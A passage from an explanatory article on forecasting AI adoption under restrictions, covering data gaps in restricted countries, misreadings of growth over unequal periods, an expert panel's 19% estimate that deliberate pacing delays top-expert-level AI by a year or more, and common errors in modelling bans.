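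The figures are least reliable for these countries. Microsoft extrapolates from its own users, and Our World in Data warns that coverage is limited in Russia, Iran and parts of China. Some of the other figures seem to be regional averages, since Venezuela, Guyana, Suriname and French Guiana have identical ones. A forecaster can reasonably conclude that restricted countries will have millions of AI users, but can't tell how many more they would have had without the restrictions.

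Even the better figures are easy to misread when they compare periods of different lengths. World use rose by about a third of a percentage point a month in both the first and second quarters of 2026, although the reported increases were 1.5 points and 1.0 point. The first figure compares a quarter with the half-year before it, and the midpoints of those periods are about four and a half months apart. The second compares two quarters, whose midpoints are three months apart. Growth in Singapore may be slowing, however. Its rate rose by 2.5 points in the first quarter and by only 0.9 in the second, reaching 64.3%, according to อินโฟเควสท์. That could mean its ceiling is not far above 65%, though one quarter is too little to tell.

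### Forecasts of an AI pause

For frontier AI, the forecaster also needs the probability of a future pause. A panel from the Swift Centre, a forecasting organisation, has come close to this by estimating the probability that deliberate pacing would delay top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) by at least 1, 6, 12 and 24 months. TED-AI is AI that is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive work. The panel made separate estimates for pacing that the US government requires and for pacing of any kind, including voluntary.

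In December 2026, Oscar reported in *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI* that the panel put the chance of deliberate pacing of any kind delaying the first TED-AI by a year or more at 19%. This is the probability of the delay itself, not of Congress passing a moratorium or the United States and China signing a treaty. A voluntary agreement among companies would count if it worked, but a treaty that everyone ignored would not. A delay at one company, such as Anthropic's six weeks, would count only if it made the first TED-AI arrive later, whoever built it.

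Oscar then added the panel's estimates to a separate forecast of when TED-AI would arrive without pacing, and the median date moved back by seven to nine months. The median can move this far even with only a 19% chance of a delay of a year or more. When the possible dates are spread over many years, an uncertain delay moves the median by roughly the average delay, and a few long delays can account for most of that average. If the delays in that 19% averaged three years, they would add about seven months by themselves. The most likely outcome is still a delay of less than a year, or none.

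The calculation assumes that pacing is equally likely whether TED-AI would come soon or late. This is questionable, because rapid progress could frighten governments into acting but would also leave them less time to act. If fear has the larger effect, pacing would mostly delay the earliest arrival dates.

### Common errors

Governments sometimes abandon a rule before enforcing it, as the United States did with its AI Diffusion Rule, yet forecasters often count a ban as soon as a government announces it. Even a ban that takes effect on time may prevent very little use at first. In the invented example, only about 85 factories in B would have been using the machine in year 3 without the ban. Most of the effect comes years later, if the ban is still in force.

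In year 10, the ban in B cuts use by 80% there but by 22% worldwide. It is also easy to mistake the first effect for the second, partly because a newspaper in B would probably report the 80%.

The last error is to treat a delay as permanent. Suppose B lifts its ban after five years and then follows its old curve five years late. In year 10, about 255 of its factories would use the machine instead of 1,383, but by year 20 it would have 1,773 instead of 1,799. Someone who checked only in year 10 would greatly overestimate the ban's lasting effect.
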